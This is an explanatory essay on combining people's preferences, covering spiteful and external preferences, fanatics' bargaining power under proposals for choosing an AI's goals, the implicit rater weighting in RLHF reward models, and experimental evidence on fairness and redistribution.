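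Leaving out people's concern for others can conflict with the Pareto condition. Suppose three adults each put a weight of 0.5 on a child's utility, and the child is selfish. A treatment would raise the child's own utility by 1 and lower each adult's by 0.4. The child favours it, and so does each adult, because 0.5 − 0.4 is positive. But the changes in personal utility add up to 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so a group that counts only personal utility would refuse a treatment that all four people want.

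Armstrong observes in *Combining individual preference utility functions* that removing all preferences about other people would also remove most preferences about social and cultural systems, including the wish that others have basic human rights. Concern for beings whose own preferences aren't counted would be lost too. If only human preferences count, for example, the combined utility function would give no weight to people's wish to protect animals, unless the animals' suffering affected those people's own lives.

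The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to count only personal preferences, which are about what a person does or gets. Preferences about what other people do or get are external preferences. A white applicant might favour a segregated law school because it improves their own chances, which is a personal preference, or because they despise black people, which is an external one. Dworkin called counting external preferences a form of double counting, and argued that it makes a person's chance of getting what they want depend on how much others like or respect them.

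Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, replies that the double-counting objection begs the question, because counting external preferences is double counting only if we have already decided that they should not count. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that excluding them undercounts the people who hold them. In Ann's case, the objection has a clear arithmetical basis, since Ben's own wishes enter the sum twice. But each person's whole utility function enters only once, so the arithmetic doesn't settle whether to give equal weight to whole utility functions or to people's wishes for their own lives.

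### Someone who wants the opposite

In the equations, spite is a negative weight on another person's utility. Suppose Cal joins the group and wants the opposite of what Ann wants, so his utility for each option is 1 minus hers. Ann and Ben both prefer C to E, but Cal prefers E to C. Whenever Ann prefers one option to another, Cal prefers the second, so the group no longer has any unanimous strict preferences. The stronger version of the Pareto condition still ranks A above D, because Ben prefers A and the other two are indifferent.

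The Pareto condition allows the group to choose against Cal's wishes, but it provides almost no guidance once he has joined, so nearly everything depends on the weights. If all three people have equal weights, Cal's utilities cancel Ann's, because the two add up to 1 for every option, and Ben decides alone. Giving Cal a weight of zero would prevent this, and people forming a coalition would have little reason to admit him. But a zero weight also ignores whatever else he wants.

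Spite can be dangerous in a large population even when nobody feels it strongly. Bernard Williams imagined an intolerant majority that dislikes the mere presence of a small minority. R. M. Hare replied that hatred intense enough to justify persecution in a utilitarian calculation is a fantasy. Chang answers that even if each victim loses a million times as much as each persecutor gains, persecution raises total utility once there are more than a million persecutors for every victim.

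### How a few fanatics can take everything

Thomas Cederborg argues in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that bargaining protects minorities better than a majority vote but can give far too much power to people who want others harmed. The paper examines a proposal to let humanity choose an AI's goals through Bostrom and Ord's parliament, in which delegates bargain as if a randomly chosen vote would decide the outcome.

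Suppose a few fanatics believe everyone else deserves to suffer as much as possible. Without an agreement, their delegates will vote for the maximum punishment. The fanatics would give up a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. Everyone else would rather suffer the lesser punishment for certain than run even a small risk of the maximum, so their delegates agree to vote for the lesser punishment.

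In a note added in 2023 to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online reference entry, Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with numbers. Suppose 1 percent of people want to harm everyone else, and that the resources which could give each of the others a benefit of +1 could instead do them harm of −100. If a randomly chosen dictator decides, the others expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

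They would be slightly better off with nothing at all, which has a utility of 0. The 1 percent can therefore demand control of all resources in exchange for doing no harm. The worse the harm they want, the more they can demand:

| Harm that 1 percent want to inflict | What the others expect without an agreement |
|---|---|
| −50 | 0.49 |
| −100 | −0.01 |
| −10,000 | −99.01 |
| −1,000,000 | −9,999.01 |

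In the last row, the others would accept a guaranteed outcome of −9,000. Cederborg points out that the lesser punishment can be almost arbitrarily terrible, as long as the AI can think of something far worse. The problem doesn't require a large population. If one of five people is a sadist, the sadist has a 20 percent chance of being the dictator, so the harm only has to be more than four times as large as the benefit.

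A ban on threats would not solve the problem, because the fanatics value the punishment for its own sake and would carry it out if they could. But the argument works only if they are willing to settle for less. If their utilities were exactly the reverse of everyone else's, as Cal's are of Ann's, any agreement that helped the others would make the fanatics worse off. There would be no deal, and a united majority could then ignore them, because the option with the most votes actually wins in this parliament.

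Yudkowsky accepted the argument and called it more than sufficient reason not to use a random dictator as the starting point for negotiations. He added that anyone who could not reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement coherent extrapolated volition.

That starting point has no obvious replacement. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg considers removing chance from the delegates' bargaining. But a united 51 percent who mildly wanted to hurt the other 49 percent would then get their way. Another idea is to allow only options that make nobody worse off. But among billions of people, every option, including doing nothing, will be worse for someone, so the delegates would have no options to vote on.

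Adding utilities with equal variance has a related weakness. Cederborg imagines someone who finds exactly one possible future acceptable and all others equally bad. With n equally likely options, this person's utilities have a standard deviation of about 1/√n on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose n is 10²² and everyone else's standard deviation is 0.3. After rescaling to equal variance, this person's utility for the acceptable future is about 10¹¹ higher than for any other, while nobody else's utilities can differ by more than about 3.3. This person therefore outweighs about 30 billion others, even if that future is the worst possible one for all of them.

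### Deciding which preferences to leave out

The obvious remedy, ignoring hostile preferences, requires more information than utilities alone provide. Chang repeats an example from Amartya Sen that has two versions. In one, the government takes money from a richer person and gives it to a poorer one. In the other, it lets the poorer person torture the richer one for pleasure. If each person's utility is the same in both versions, a rule that uses only utilities has to treat redistribution and torture as equally good. To distinguish them, a rule must also consider what people's preferences are about or why people have them.

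In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi wanted to count the preferences people would have if they were fully informed and reasoned carefully, except those motivated by sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that utilitarian morality rests on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help them hurt another out of malice. But motives can be difficult to classify. Someone who wants a rich neighbour to pay more tax may feel envy or may think the present tax is unjust, and may rank the possible taxes the same way in either case. Harsanyi regretted that the philosopher Leonard Nelson, who had distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests, gave no clear formal criterion, but did not supply one himself.

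Armstrong considers removing only preferences for others to suffer, but notes that it is hard to tell wanting a higher status from wanting others to have a lower one. We could avoid judging motives by deleting every negative weight from the equations, but this would treat ordinary ambition as spite. If Ben values his lead over Ann, his utility might be b + 0.2·(b − a), which equals 1.2b − 0.2a. The same function also describes someone who wants Ann to do badly.

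Armstrong's rule would still allow punishment that deters crime or gives a victim retribution, but not punishment for the sake of abstract justice. This is a moral position that many people reject. Armstrong suggests that people might agree to the rule anyway, because they tend to care more about their own lives than about controlling others. But if people negotiate from a random-dictator baseline, the fanatics can demand concessions in return for agreeing.

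Another approach uses a moral judgment the group has already made. Dworkin argued that utilitarians who give everyone's preferences equal weight already have a reason to reject a Nazi's preference that Jews' preferences count for less. This requires no new principle, but it doesn't cover every hostile preference, because a sadist may agree that the victim's preferences count equally and still enjoy the victim's pain.

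Cederborg proposes counting a preference about another person only if it expresses concern for that person's well-being or if that person approves of counting it. The fanatics' wish to punish others would then no longer count, so their delegates could not use it to extract concessions. Nobody would have to draw up a list of bad motives, and people could still consent to being the object of rivalry or criticism.

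The rule requires deciding which preferences are about Steve and what counts as concern for his well-being. A fanatic, for example, may sincerely believe that suffering will save Steve's soul. Cederborg thinks any common-sense reading of the terms would remove the threat of maximum punishment, which is plausible for eternal torture but less so for milder religious discipline. The rule can also protect the wrong person. If Steve is a tyrant, his subjects' wish to see him punished for its own sake would not count without his approval, though their wish to be free of him would, because it is about their own lives. People who believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer would therefore not see the rule as neutral. Cederborg does not claim that it is, and accepts that someone who hates all humans would have no reason to want it.

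## How AI reward models weigh the people whose judgments they learn from

Companies that build language models already combine many people's preferences, usually without stating how much each person counts. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developers fit one reward model to all the raters' choices, and this model gives every answer a single score. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

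*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on this method, points out that it treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared opinion. If raters want different things, fitting one score to all of them weighs their preferences against one another, even if nobody intended it. The raters are often contractors who do not represent the public. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the resulting model then follows an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences.

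### From paired choices to a Borda count

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers x and y have scores r(x) and r(y), the chance that a rater picks x is

P(x over y) = 1/(1 + e^(r(y) − r(x))).

If the scores are equal, x has a 50 percent chance of being chosen, and if x scores 1 point higher, the chance is 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

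If the developers have unlimited data and can give each answer any score, the best-fitting scores make the average win rate that the formula predicts for each answer equal its actual average win rate. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate against the same opponents, so the scores rank answers by their average win rate. This is the same order that a Borda count produces, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it.

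To see the weights this implies, suppose that 100 raters compare five answers, A to E, and that each rater has either Ann's preferences or Ben's. Raters pick the answer they like better, except that those like Ann toss a coin between A and D. The table shows how often A, B and C win against the other answers.

| Raters like Ann | Raters like Ben | Comparisons | A | B | C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
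| 45 | 55 | All pairs equally often | 53.1% | 66.3% | 63.8% | B |
| 54 | 46 | All pairs equally often | 58.8% | 59.5% | 61.5% | C |
| 60 | 40 | All pairs equally often | 62.5% | 55.0% | 60.0% | A |
| 54 | 46 | D appears twice as often | 61.6% | 56.8% | 58.4% | A |

In the first three rows, each group of raters counts in proportion to its size, so whoever recruits the raters sets the weights. In the second row, A would beat every other answer in a majority vote, but C gets the highest score because it does fairly well with everyone. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers first replace the raters' choices on each pair of answers with the majority's choice. The fitted model then ranks answers by how many of these majority votes they win, so A comes first.

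In the last row, only the comparisons change. A does well against D, so showing D more often helps A. Including two nearly identical wordings of D would have the same effect, much as extra versions of D did under equal variance. This matters for language models because they produce many paraphrases of the same answer. One remedy is to give less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone still has to decide which answers count as close.

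Small differences in score can have large effects on the trained model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original model's probability of each answer by e^(k·r), up to a common factor, where r is the answer's score and the developers choose k. If k is 10 and one answer scores 0.2 higher than another, training raises its probability relative to the other's by a factor of about seven.

### When the scores reverse a unanimous preference

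A reward model fitted with a separate score for each answer always ranks answer x above answer y if every rater prefers x. But a real reward model must score answers no rater has seen, so it calculates scores from features of the text. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that if the score is a weighted sum of features, the model can rank x below y even though every rater prefers x.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how a reward model can reverse a preference even when it learns from a single rater. Suppose the rater values an answer at 0.1 times its first feature plus its second. Answers P, Q and R have features (1, 0), (−0.01, 0.01) and (0, 0), so their values are 0.1, 0.009 and 0. The reward model also uses a weighted sum, but the squares of its two weights must add up to 1. The best fit puts almost all the weight on the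 first feature, because this separates P from the other two most clearly. Q then scores about −0.01 and R scores 0, so the model ranks R above Q, although the rater prefers Q. With several raters, this can happen without an explicit limit on the weights, because disagreement between raters already penalizes large differences in score.

Hollender and Kraiczy show that the problem persists for more flexible reward models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and some small neural networks. Better data can help, because a weighted sum of features respects unanimity when the differences between the compared answers all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. Even then, the weighted sum can contradict a consistent set of majority preferences, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it should always follow them. With two groups of raters, following the majority would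 mean switching entirely from one group's view to the other's once the second group's share passed 50 percent.

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measure how much the scores must change to meet these conditions anyway. They add a correction to each answer's score and look for the smallest total correction that makes the scores respect every unanimous preference, and every majority preference that remains after they break any cycles. For a fixed minimum gap between scores, this total can grow with the square of the number of answers. The corrections also don't help with new answers, so Nasipuri and colleagues look for feature weights that cause few violations without corrections.

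They test the method on 500 questions from an experiment with an AI mediator, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements. The standard fit reverses 17.5 percent of the majority and unanimous preferences, and 2.2 percent of the unanimous ones alone. Their method reduces these figures to 1.4 and 0.4 percent. The researchers calculated these figures on the same statements they used to fit the scores, so the figures don't measure how either method would do on new statements.

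### How much average utility the fit can lose

A reward model could respect every unanimous preference and still serve people badly on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a person with utilities u(x) and u(y) picks x with probability

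1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).

The number β is the same for everybody and measures how reliably people pick what they prefer. If β is 5, someone whose utilities for two answers differ by 1 picks their preferred answer 99 percent of the time, and someone whose utilities differ by 0.1 does so 62 percent of the time. The first person has ten times as much at stake, but their rate is only about four times as far from 50 percent.

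Strong preferences therefore count for too little. Suppose about 20 percent of people have a utility of 1 for x and 0 for y, while the rest have 0 for x and 0.1 for y. Each answer then wins half of the comparisons, although the average utility is 0.20 for x and 0.08 for y. If x is one of many answers and all the others have the same utilities as y, every pair splits evenly, so nothing in the data distinguishes x from the others.

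Gölz and colleagues use cases like this to prove that no method with one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below about β/2, or 2.5 when β is 5. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. Instead of scoring answers, it looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average. RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about β when β is large, and at most 6.4 when β is 5.

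These figures assume that the language model may give any answer. In practice, developers keep the tuned model close to the original, and RLHF can then do much worse. Suppose β is 10 and two people in 10,000 have a utility of 1 for answer y and 0 for answers x and z. Everyone else has a utility of 1 for z, 0.1 for x and 0 for y. Almost everyone picks z over x or y, but y's few supporters almost always pick y over z, so y beats z slightly more often than x does. If z appears about 25,000 times as often as x or y in the comparisons, these rare wins give y a higher score than x. If the original model almost never produces z, the tuned model has to stay close to that behavior and will move towards y. The average utility of y is 0.0002, against 0.1 for x, so people get one five-hundredth of the utility they could have had.

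The example depends on its extreme numbers. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show that losses of this kind come from a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the original model tends to give. Without that mismatch, the distortion of RLHF with capped rewards is within a constant factor of the best possible. A developer who collects comparisons of the model's own answers can therefore avoid the exponential losses, but not the loss that comes from seeing one choice per person.

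### What choices between pairs leave out

In the example with 20 and 80 percent, swapping the names of x and y gives a population that prefers y on average, but both populations split evenly between the two answers. Asking everyone twice doesn't distinguish them either, because as many people pick x both times as pick y both times, and these proportions are the same in both populations. Asking a third time does, provided that each person answers independently each time. In the population that prefers x on average, 24 percent pick x all three times and 19 percent pick y all three times. In the other population, these figures are reversed.

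*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) proves that however many times each person repeats a comparison, two populations can give identical data but have opposite rankings by average utility. With d repetitions, the data depend only on the average, across people, of each power up to d of a person's chance of picking x. Two populations can match on all of these averages but differ in how strong their preferences are.

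Asking raters different questions can reveal more about their preferences than repeating the same ones. Halpern and colleagues report that if preferences depend on known features of the answers, then under mild conditions two comparisons per rater can be enough to identify which kinds of preferences exist and how common they are. Asking raters to pick the best of three answers can also identify this under suitable assumptions. Decision times may provide further evidence, since people tend to choose faster when they care more.

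Even unlimited comparisons, however, do not fix a common scale. If we double all of Ann's utilities and halve her β, the probability of each choice stays the same, so her choices reveal only the product of β and her utilities. If we assume that β is equal for everyone, we treat more consistent raters as if they care more, and a careful rater counts for more than a hurried one who has just as much at stake. Response times have the same problem, because some people are slower than others whatever they are deciding.

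### Training with stated weights

Some researchers estimate the preferences of each person or group separately and then combine them by an explicit rule. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) give each person a stated weight and, citing Harsanyi's theorem, maximize the weighted sum of utilities. They measure each person's gain relative to a baseline in which the model picks between two answers at random. The planner can also limit how much any person or group may lose, and one version of this limit protects whoever is worst off.

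Equal weights do not guarantee equal influence in this method. Wojtowicz and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry formula without a separate β, so someone who answers more consistently has larger utilities and more influence. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that people have no reason to exaggerate if the planner chooses between two answers by a vote that records only which one each person prefers. But such a vote ignores how much each person has at stake, as in the kindergarten example.

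Other methods assign the weights to groups:

- MaxMin-RLHF maximizes the utility of the worst-served group. *APPA* (2026) objects that each training step then uses only that group's preferences, and proposes weights that adapt but never leave a group out. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) finds that MaxMin-RLHF performs much worse when some groups supply far less data than others.
- Proportional methods aim for a mixture of answers. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes a condition under which the model must reproduce each group's preferences in proportion to its share of the population.
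- The Nash product favours answers that benefit everyone. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The sums are equal, but the product for two people is 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second. One comparison per person can't show which of the two answers has the larger product.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested a method that serves several groups at once, even when people belong to more than one. The method keeps a separate mixture of answers for each group. For each new rater, it combines the mixtures of that person's groups, then updates those mixtures using the person's single choice.

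Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. They used ratings set aside from training to measure how satisfied each group would be. Nash learning, which gives everyone the same mixture of coffees, had an average distortion of 1.28 for the worst-served group, meaning that the group's best fixed mixture would have given it 28 percent more utility. The new method reduced the figure to 1.08 and did better for every group tested.

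Much of this improvement is possible because different people can drink different coffee. If Ann and Ben could each have their own answer, she would get A, he would get B, and nobody would need to weigh her preferences against his. The method helps much less when everyone must share one decision. Its guarantee is also weaker for small groups. A group with a quarter of another's members needs a sample four times as large for the same guarantee, unless the developers recruit extra raters from it.

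All of these group methods require developers to decide which groups to recognize. If the developers count Ann's supporters as two groups and Ben's as one, a rule that gives every group equal weight favours Ann. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that people should set the groups' weights democratically, for instance through a council that deliberates with expert advice. The council would need its own rule for combining its members' views.

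## What people say when asked how to weigh one another

A council that sets weights democratically works best if its members broadly agree about distribution. Researchers have tested how much people agree, mostly by having them divide money between strangers or choose a rule before they know how it will affect them.

### Choosing a rule before knowing one's place

Harsanyi and Rawls reached different conclusions about what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, blame this on their method, since each imagined alone how a varied group would reason. They put the question to real groups instead. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), which repeats the experiment with AI agents, describes the original design. Thirty-four groups of five students considered four rules for distributing income:

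- Make the lowest income as high as possible.
- Make the average income as high as possible.
- Make the average as high as possible while guaranteeing everyone a set minimum.
- Make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

Each student ranked the rules and saw which income distribution each rule would select. In each of four practice rounds, students picked a rule, drew an income class at random and received one dollar for every 10,000 dollars of income. Each group then discussed the rules until all five members agreed on one, without knowing which distributions it would apply to.

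The groups agreed, and they overwhelmingly chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, which is neither Rawls's rule nor Harsanyi's. But this rule leaves open how high the minimum should be. If Ann's and Ben's numbers were incomes, a minimum of 0.3 or less would select A, and any minimum between 0.3 and 0.63 would select C. Requiring unanimity also gives people a reason to accept a rule they find only tolerable.

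Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, ran five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant harvested trees alongside three other players, who were really bots, and some of the four had much denser fields than others. The participant chose whether an AI assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or maximize the total harvest by helping those with the best fields. Some participants chose behind the veil, before learning which field was theirs, and the rest chose afterwards.

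People behind the veil of ignorance, who did not know their field, chose to help the worst-off more often than people who knew it. In a study with 890 participants, the veil multiplied the odds of that choice by 2.6. If half of the people who knew their field had made that choice, 72 percent of those behind the veil would have made it. In a smaller study, the veil multiplied the odds by 9.3, but the confidence interval was wide, from 2.7 to 37.6.

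The researchers then assigned everyone a new field and asked again. Among people who had chosen to help the worst-off and now had a selfish reason to switch, 66 percent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their position. Among people who had chosen to maximize the harvest and now had a selfish reason to switch, only about 30 percent kept their principle, whether or not they had first chosen behind the veil.

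The wording may explain part of the result. When the researchers replaced the descriptions with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only bar charts, they found no significant effect of the veil, although that study had only 235 participants. Participants also had only two principles to choose from, so nobody could pick the guaranteed minimum that Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups preferred.

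It is also unclear what motivates people behind a veil. In Weidinger and colleagues' first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for about half of the variation in choices, while their attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 percent. But people explained their choices afterwards and may have been justifying them. *In front of and behind the veil of ignorance* (Bjerk, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment in which people's views on redistribution became more extreme as they grew more certain of their own income. Bjerk concludes that most people want redistribution as insurance against bad luck, which would give them little reason to support it once they know they are safe.

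People can also judge impartially as outsiders who divide things between others. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021) review the evidence in *Empirical research on ethical preferences* and report that people's preferences in this role differ from those they have behind a veil of ignorance. Many people also reject the principle, built into most equality-sensitive rules, that moving money from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement.

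### Luck, merit and the cost of sharing

The largest experiments put people in the outsider's role. In *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden recruited 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians and made each responsible for a pair of workers who had done the same online job. One worker would get six dollars and the other nothing, unless the participant redistributed the money. Some participants learned that a lottery had picked the winner, and others that the winner had been more productive. For a third group, a lottery also picked the winner, but half of any money taken from the winner disappeared.

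The researchers measured inequality as the gap between the two workers' pay divided by their total pay. Americans left an average gap of 0.43 and Norwegians 0.24. With six dollars to share, that is about $4.29 for one worker and $1.71 for the other in the United States, and $3.72 and $2.28 in Norway. People in both countries accepted much more inequality when it reflected productivity, but the cost of redistribution made almost no difference. Conservatives accepted more inequality than other people in both countries, though the difference between the countries was larger.

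Each participant made only one decision, so the researchers compared groups to estimate how common each view of fairness was. They counted people as egalitarians if they split the money equally even when productivity had decided who won, and as libertarians if they let a lottery winner keep all of it. Meritocrats accept inequality from productivity but not from luck, so their estimated share is the percentage of people who accepted inequality from productivity minus the percentage who accepted it from luck. This was 37.5 percent in the United States and 42.5 percent in Norway. Libertarians were more common in the United States, and egalitarians were more common in Norway.

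*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* reports average gaps of 0.37 when luck decided, 0.42 when luck decided and redistribution was costly, and 0.68 when productivity decided. The pattern therefore extends well beyond the United States and Norway, but views on whether inequality caused by luck is fair differ greatly between countries.

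Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* reports that Norwegians left the least inequality of any country and Chinese participants left the most. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release from September 2026, reports that most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains from luck. In a follow-up described in NHH's *Fair or Unfair?*, adults decided how to pay two children for the same task. In Norway, 62 percent equalized the pay completely, compared with 19 percent in Shanghai. Some participants who left the money alone may have been reluctant to intervene, so their choices do not necessarily show that they thought the inequality was fair.

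A national average also hides disagreement within the country. Bechert and Osberg (2026), in *Great Plains, Few Peaks*, describe egalitarian majorities alongside inegalitarian minorities. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, report that richer people tend to be more meritocratic than poorer people in the same country.

These findings are a problem for all the rules in the earlier sections that use only people's utilities. If Ann had worked for option A and Ben had done nothing, a meritocrat might want to give her more weight, but her utilities would not show that she had worked.

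### From a choice to a weight

Economists can estimate how much weight someone gives to richer and poorer people by asking them to choose between transfers and finding the point at which they are indifferent. Capozza and Srinivasan (2024), in *Who Should Get Money?*, did this with about 4,000 Americans. Suppose one person has an after-tax income of $35,000 and another has $70,000. The basic option takes $500 from the richer person and gives it to the poorer one. Each alternative takes more from the richer person. The poorer person's extra gain varies across the alternatives, from a small fraction of the extra amount taken to many times that amount.

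Imagine a participant who rejects taking 1,125 dollars to give 875, but accepts taking 1,050 to give 950. Capozza and Srinivasan assume that the midpoint, taking 1,087.50 to give 912.50, is exactly as good to this participant as the basic option. Compared with the basic option, the richer person loses another 587.50 dollars and the poorer one gains another 412.50. For these to balance, a dollar for the richer person must have a weight of

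412.50 / 587.50 ≈ 0.70,

if a dollar for the poorer person has a weight of 1.

To extend this to other incomes, the researchers assume that a person's weight is proportional to their income raised to some power v. Doubling the income then multiplies the weight by 2 to the power v, so this participant has

v = ln(0.702) / ln(2) ≈ −0.51.

A negative v favours poorer people, and a v of 0 gives every dollar the same weight. The experiment compared seven recipients with incomes from $8,000 to $500,000, and the researchers fitted v to all the choices together.

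The average v was −0.34, so a dollar for someone with twice the income counts for about 79 cents. (The paper gives 66 cents because it subtracts 34 percent, an approximation that works only for small differences in income.) Sixty-five percent of participants had a negative v, meaning they gave more weight to poorer recipients, and the other 35 percent gave more weight to richer ones. The incomes they saw were after taxes and benefits, so some of the 35 percent may have wanted to undo part of the existing redistribution. Republicans and people with above-average incomes favoured the poor less strongly than others did.

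The estimate also depended heavily on how the researchers set up the choice:

| Version of the experiment | v | Value of a dollar for someone with twice the income |
|---|---|---|
| Take from the richer person, give to the poorer | −0.37 | 77 cents |
| Same outcomes, described as gifts to both | −0.51 | 70 cents |
| Every pair includes someone with an income of $500,000 | −0.10 | 93 cents |
| Real recipients with exact incomes | −0.53 | 69 cents |
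| Imaginary recipients with exact incomes | −0.76 | 59 cents |
| Income brackets, chooser unaffected | −0.07 | 95 cents |
| Income brackets, chooser may be affected | −0.46 | 73 cents |

The figure with the 500,000-dollar recipient is low partly because the list of transfers limited how strongly people could favour the poor. The other differences are also large. Giving people a personal stake moved v from −0.07 to −0.46. The two versions in which unaffected people made choices about real recipients, one with exact incomes and one with income brackets, differed by even more.

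### From money to satisfaction

Someone may give more weight to a poorer person's money because it does that person more good, because that person is worse off, or because they think the richer person did not earn their income. In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) tried to isolate concern for the worse-off by asking about life satisfaction instead of money. They asked 2,068 British adults how important it is to raise someone's satisfaction by one point from different starting levels on a scale from 0 to 10. Respondents had to value a rise from 2 to 3 at 100 and could give any other one-point rise a value between 0 and 100.

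| Rise in satisfaction | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7 | 7 to 8 | 8 to 9 | 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median importance | 100 | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

To summarize these answers in one number, Layard and Oparina assume that the importance of a step is proportional to its starting level raised to the power −α. The parameter α measures aversion to inequality. At 0, every gain in satisfaction counts equally, and as α grows the rule approaches maximin. The values for the lowest and highest steps alone suggest

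α = ln(100/49) / ln(9/2) ≈ 0.47.

Fitting all the steps that respondents could rate freely gives a value of 0.48, which is close to adding up the square roots of people's satisfaction. The median answers imply that raising the satisfaction of 1,000 people from 2 to 3 is better than raising that of 1,500 people from 8 to 9.

The survey design may have encouraged such answers. Because 100 was the maximum, nobody could say that helping happier people was more important than helping someone at 2. Aversion to inequality also varied with people's own satisfaction, with an α of 0.14 among those who rated theirs at 10 and about 0.5 in most groups at 7 or below. People under 35 were more averse than those over 55 (0.55 against 0.36). Richer respondents were somewhat more averse than poorer ones, the opposite of what we would expect from self-interest if money makes people more satisfied.

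How the question is asked can affect the answer more than who is asked. Layard and Oparina report that studies of income usually find an α from 0.1 to 0.5 when people judge transfers between individuals, but from 1 to more than 3 when they compare whole societies. If one person has twice another's income, a pound for the poorer person gets about 1.2 times the weight of a pound for the richer one when α is 0.3, and eight times the weight when α is 3.

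Even if people agreed on α, that would not determine how to choose for Ann and Ben. Suppose their utilities are proportional to life satisfaction, with everyone's best option at 10. The table applies α = 0.48 to three cases that differ only in how bad their worst options are.

| Ann's satisfaction at her worst | Ben's satisfaction at his worst | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | C |
| 0 | 5 | A |
| 5 | 0 | B |

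The aversion to inequality is the same in each row, and Ann and Ben would make the same choices between gambles. Yet any of the three options can win, depending on how Ann's and Ben's levels of satisfaction compare. Layard and Oparina assume that a 6 means roughly the same for everyone. Most other studies avoid the problem by having people divide money or trees, which all the recipients presumably want. These studies therefore offer little evidence about how to weigh people who want different things or differ in how strongly they want them.

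### What information and discussion might change

Better information could resolve some disagreements about redistribution. A meritocrat who thinks incomes mostly reflect effort has a reason to support higher taxes if she learns that they mostly reflect luck. Almås and colleagues find that people's beliefs about the source of inequality and their ideas of what is fair both help explain their views on policy.

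But factual errors do not seem to explain all of the disagreement. Participants in the 60 countries knew whether luck or productivity had decided who got the money, and what redistribution would cost, yet they disagreed about what to do. Capozza and Srinivasan also found no sign that people's weights reflected mistaken beliefs about taxes, income mobility or the number of people with low incomes.

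Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments with students showed that discussion can bring small groups to agreement, but the groups had to settle on one of four rules and had little money at stake. The tree-harvesting studies tested whether people would keep a principle when their position changed, and most of these studies took about eleven minutes. Neither comes close to testing what people would think after years of reflection and with far more knowledge about one another's lives.

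The British survey suggests that understanding the questions can matter a great deal even on a much smaller scale. The 21 percent of respondents who said the questions made no sense to them had an α of −0.10, which slightly favours people who are already satisfied. The 27 percent who said the questions made complete sense had an α of 0.61. Those who understood the questions tended to be better educated, so the gap may not show how anyone's view would change if they understood the questions better.

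## What extrapolating preferences removes and what it leaves

People's answers in a survey or a short experiment may rest on mistakes they would correct with more time. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a very capable AI work out what people would want without such mistakes.

### From a mistaken request to a volition

In Yudkowsky's first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred would not simply hand him box A. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was his volition. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the same idea to all of humanity. The AI models each person's mind and predicts what they would want if they:

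- knew more
- thought faster, which includes reasoning better
- were more the people they wished they were
- had "grown up farther together", so that they had influenced one another for longer.

The third change addresses desires that people would rather not have. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred and makes up the excuse that Steve hurts others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own hatred. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the AI would not treat killing Steve as part of Fred's volition.

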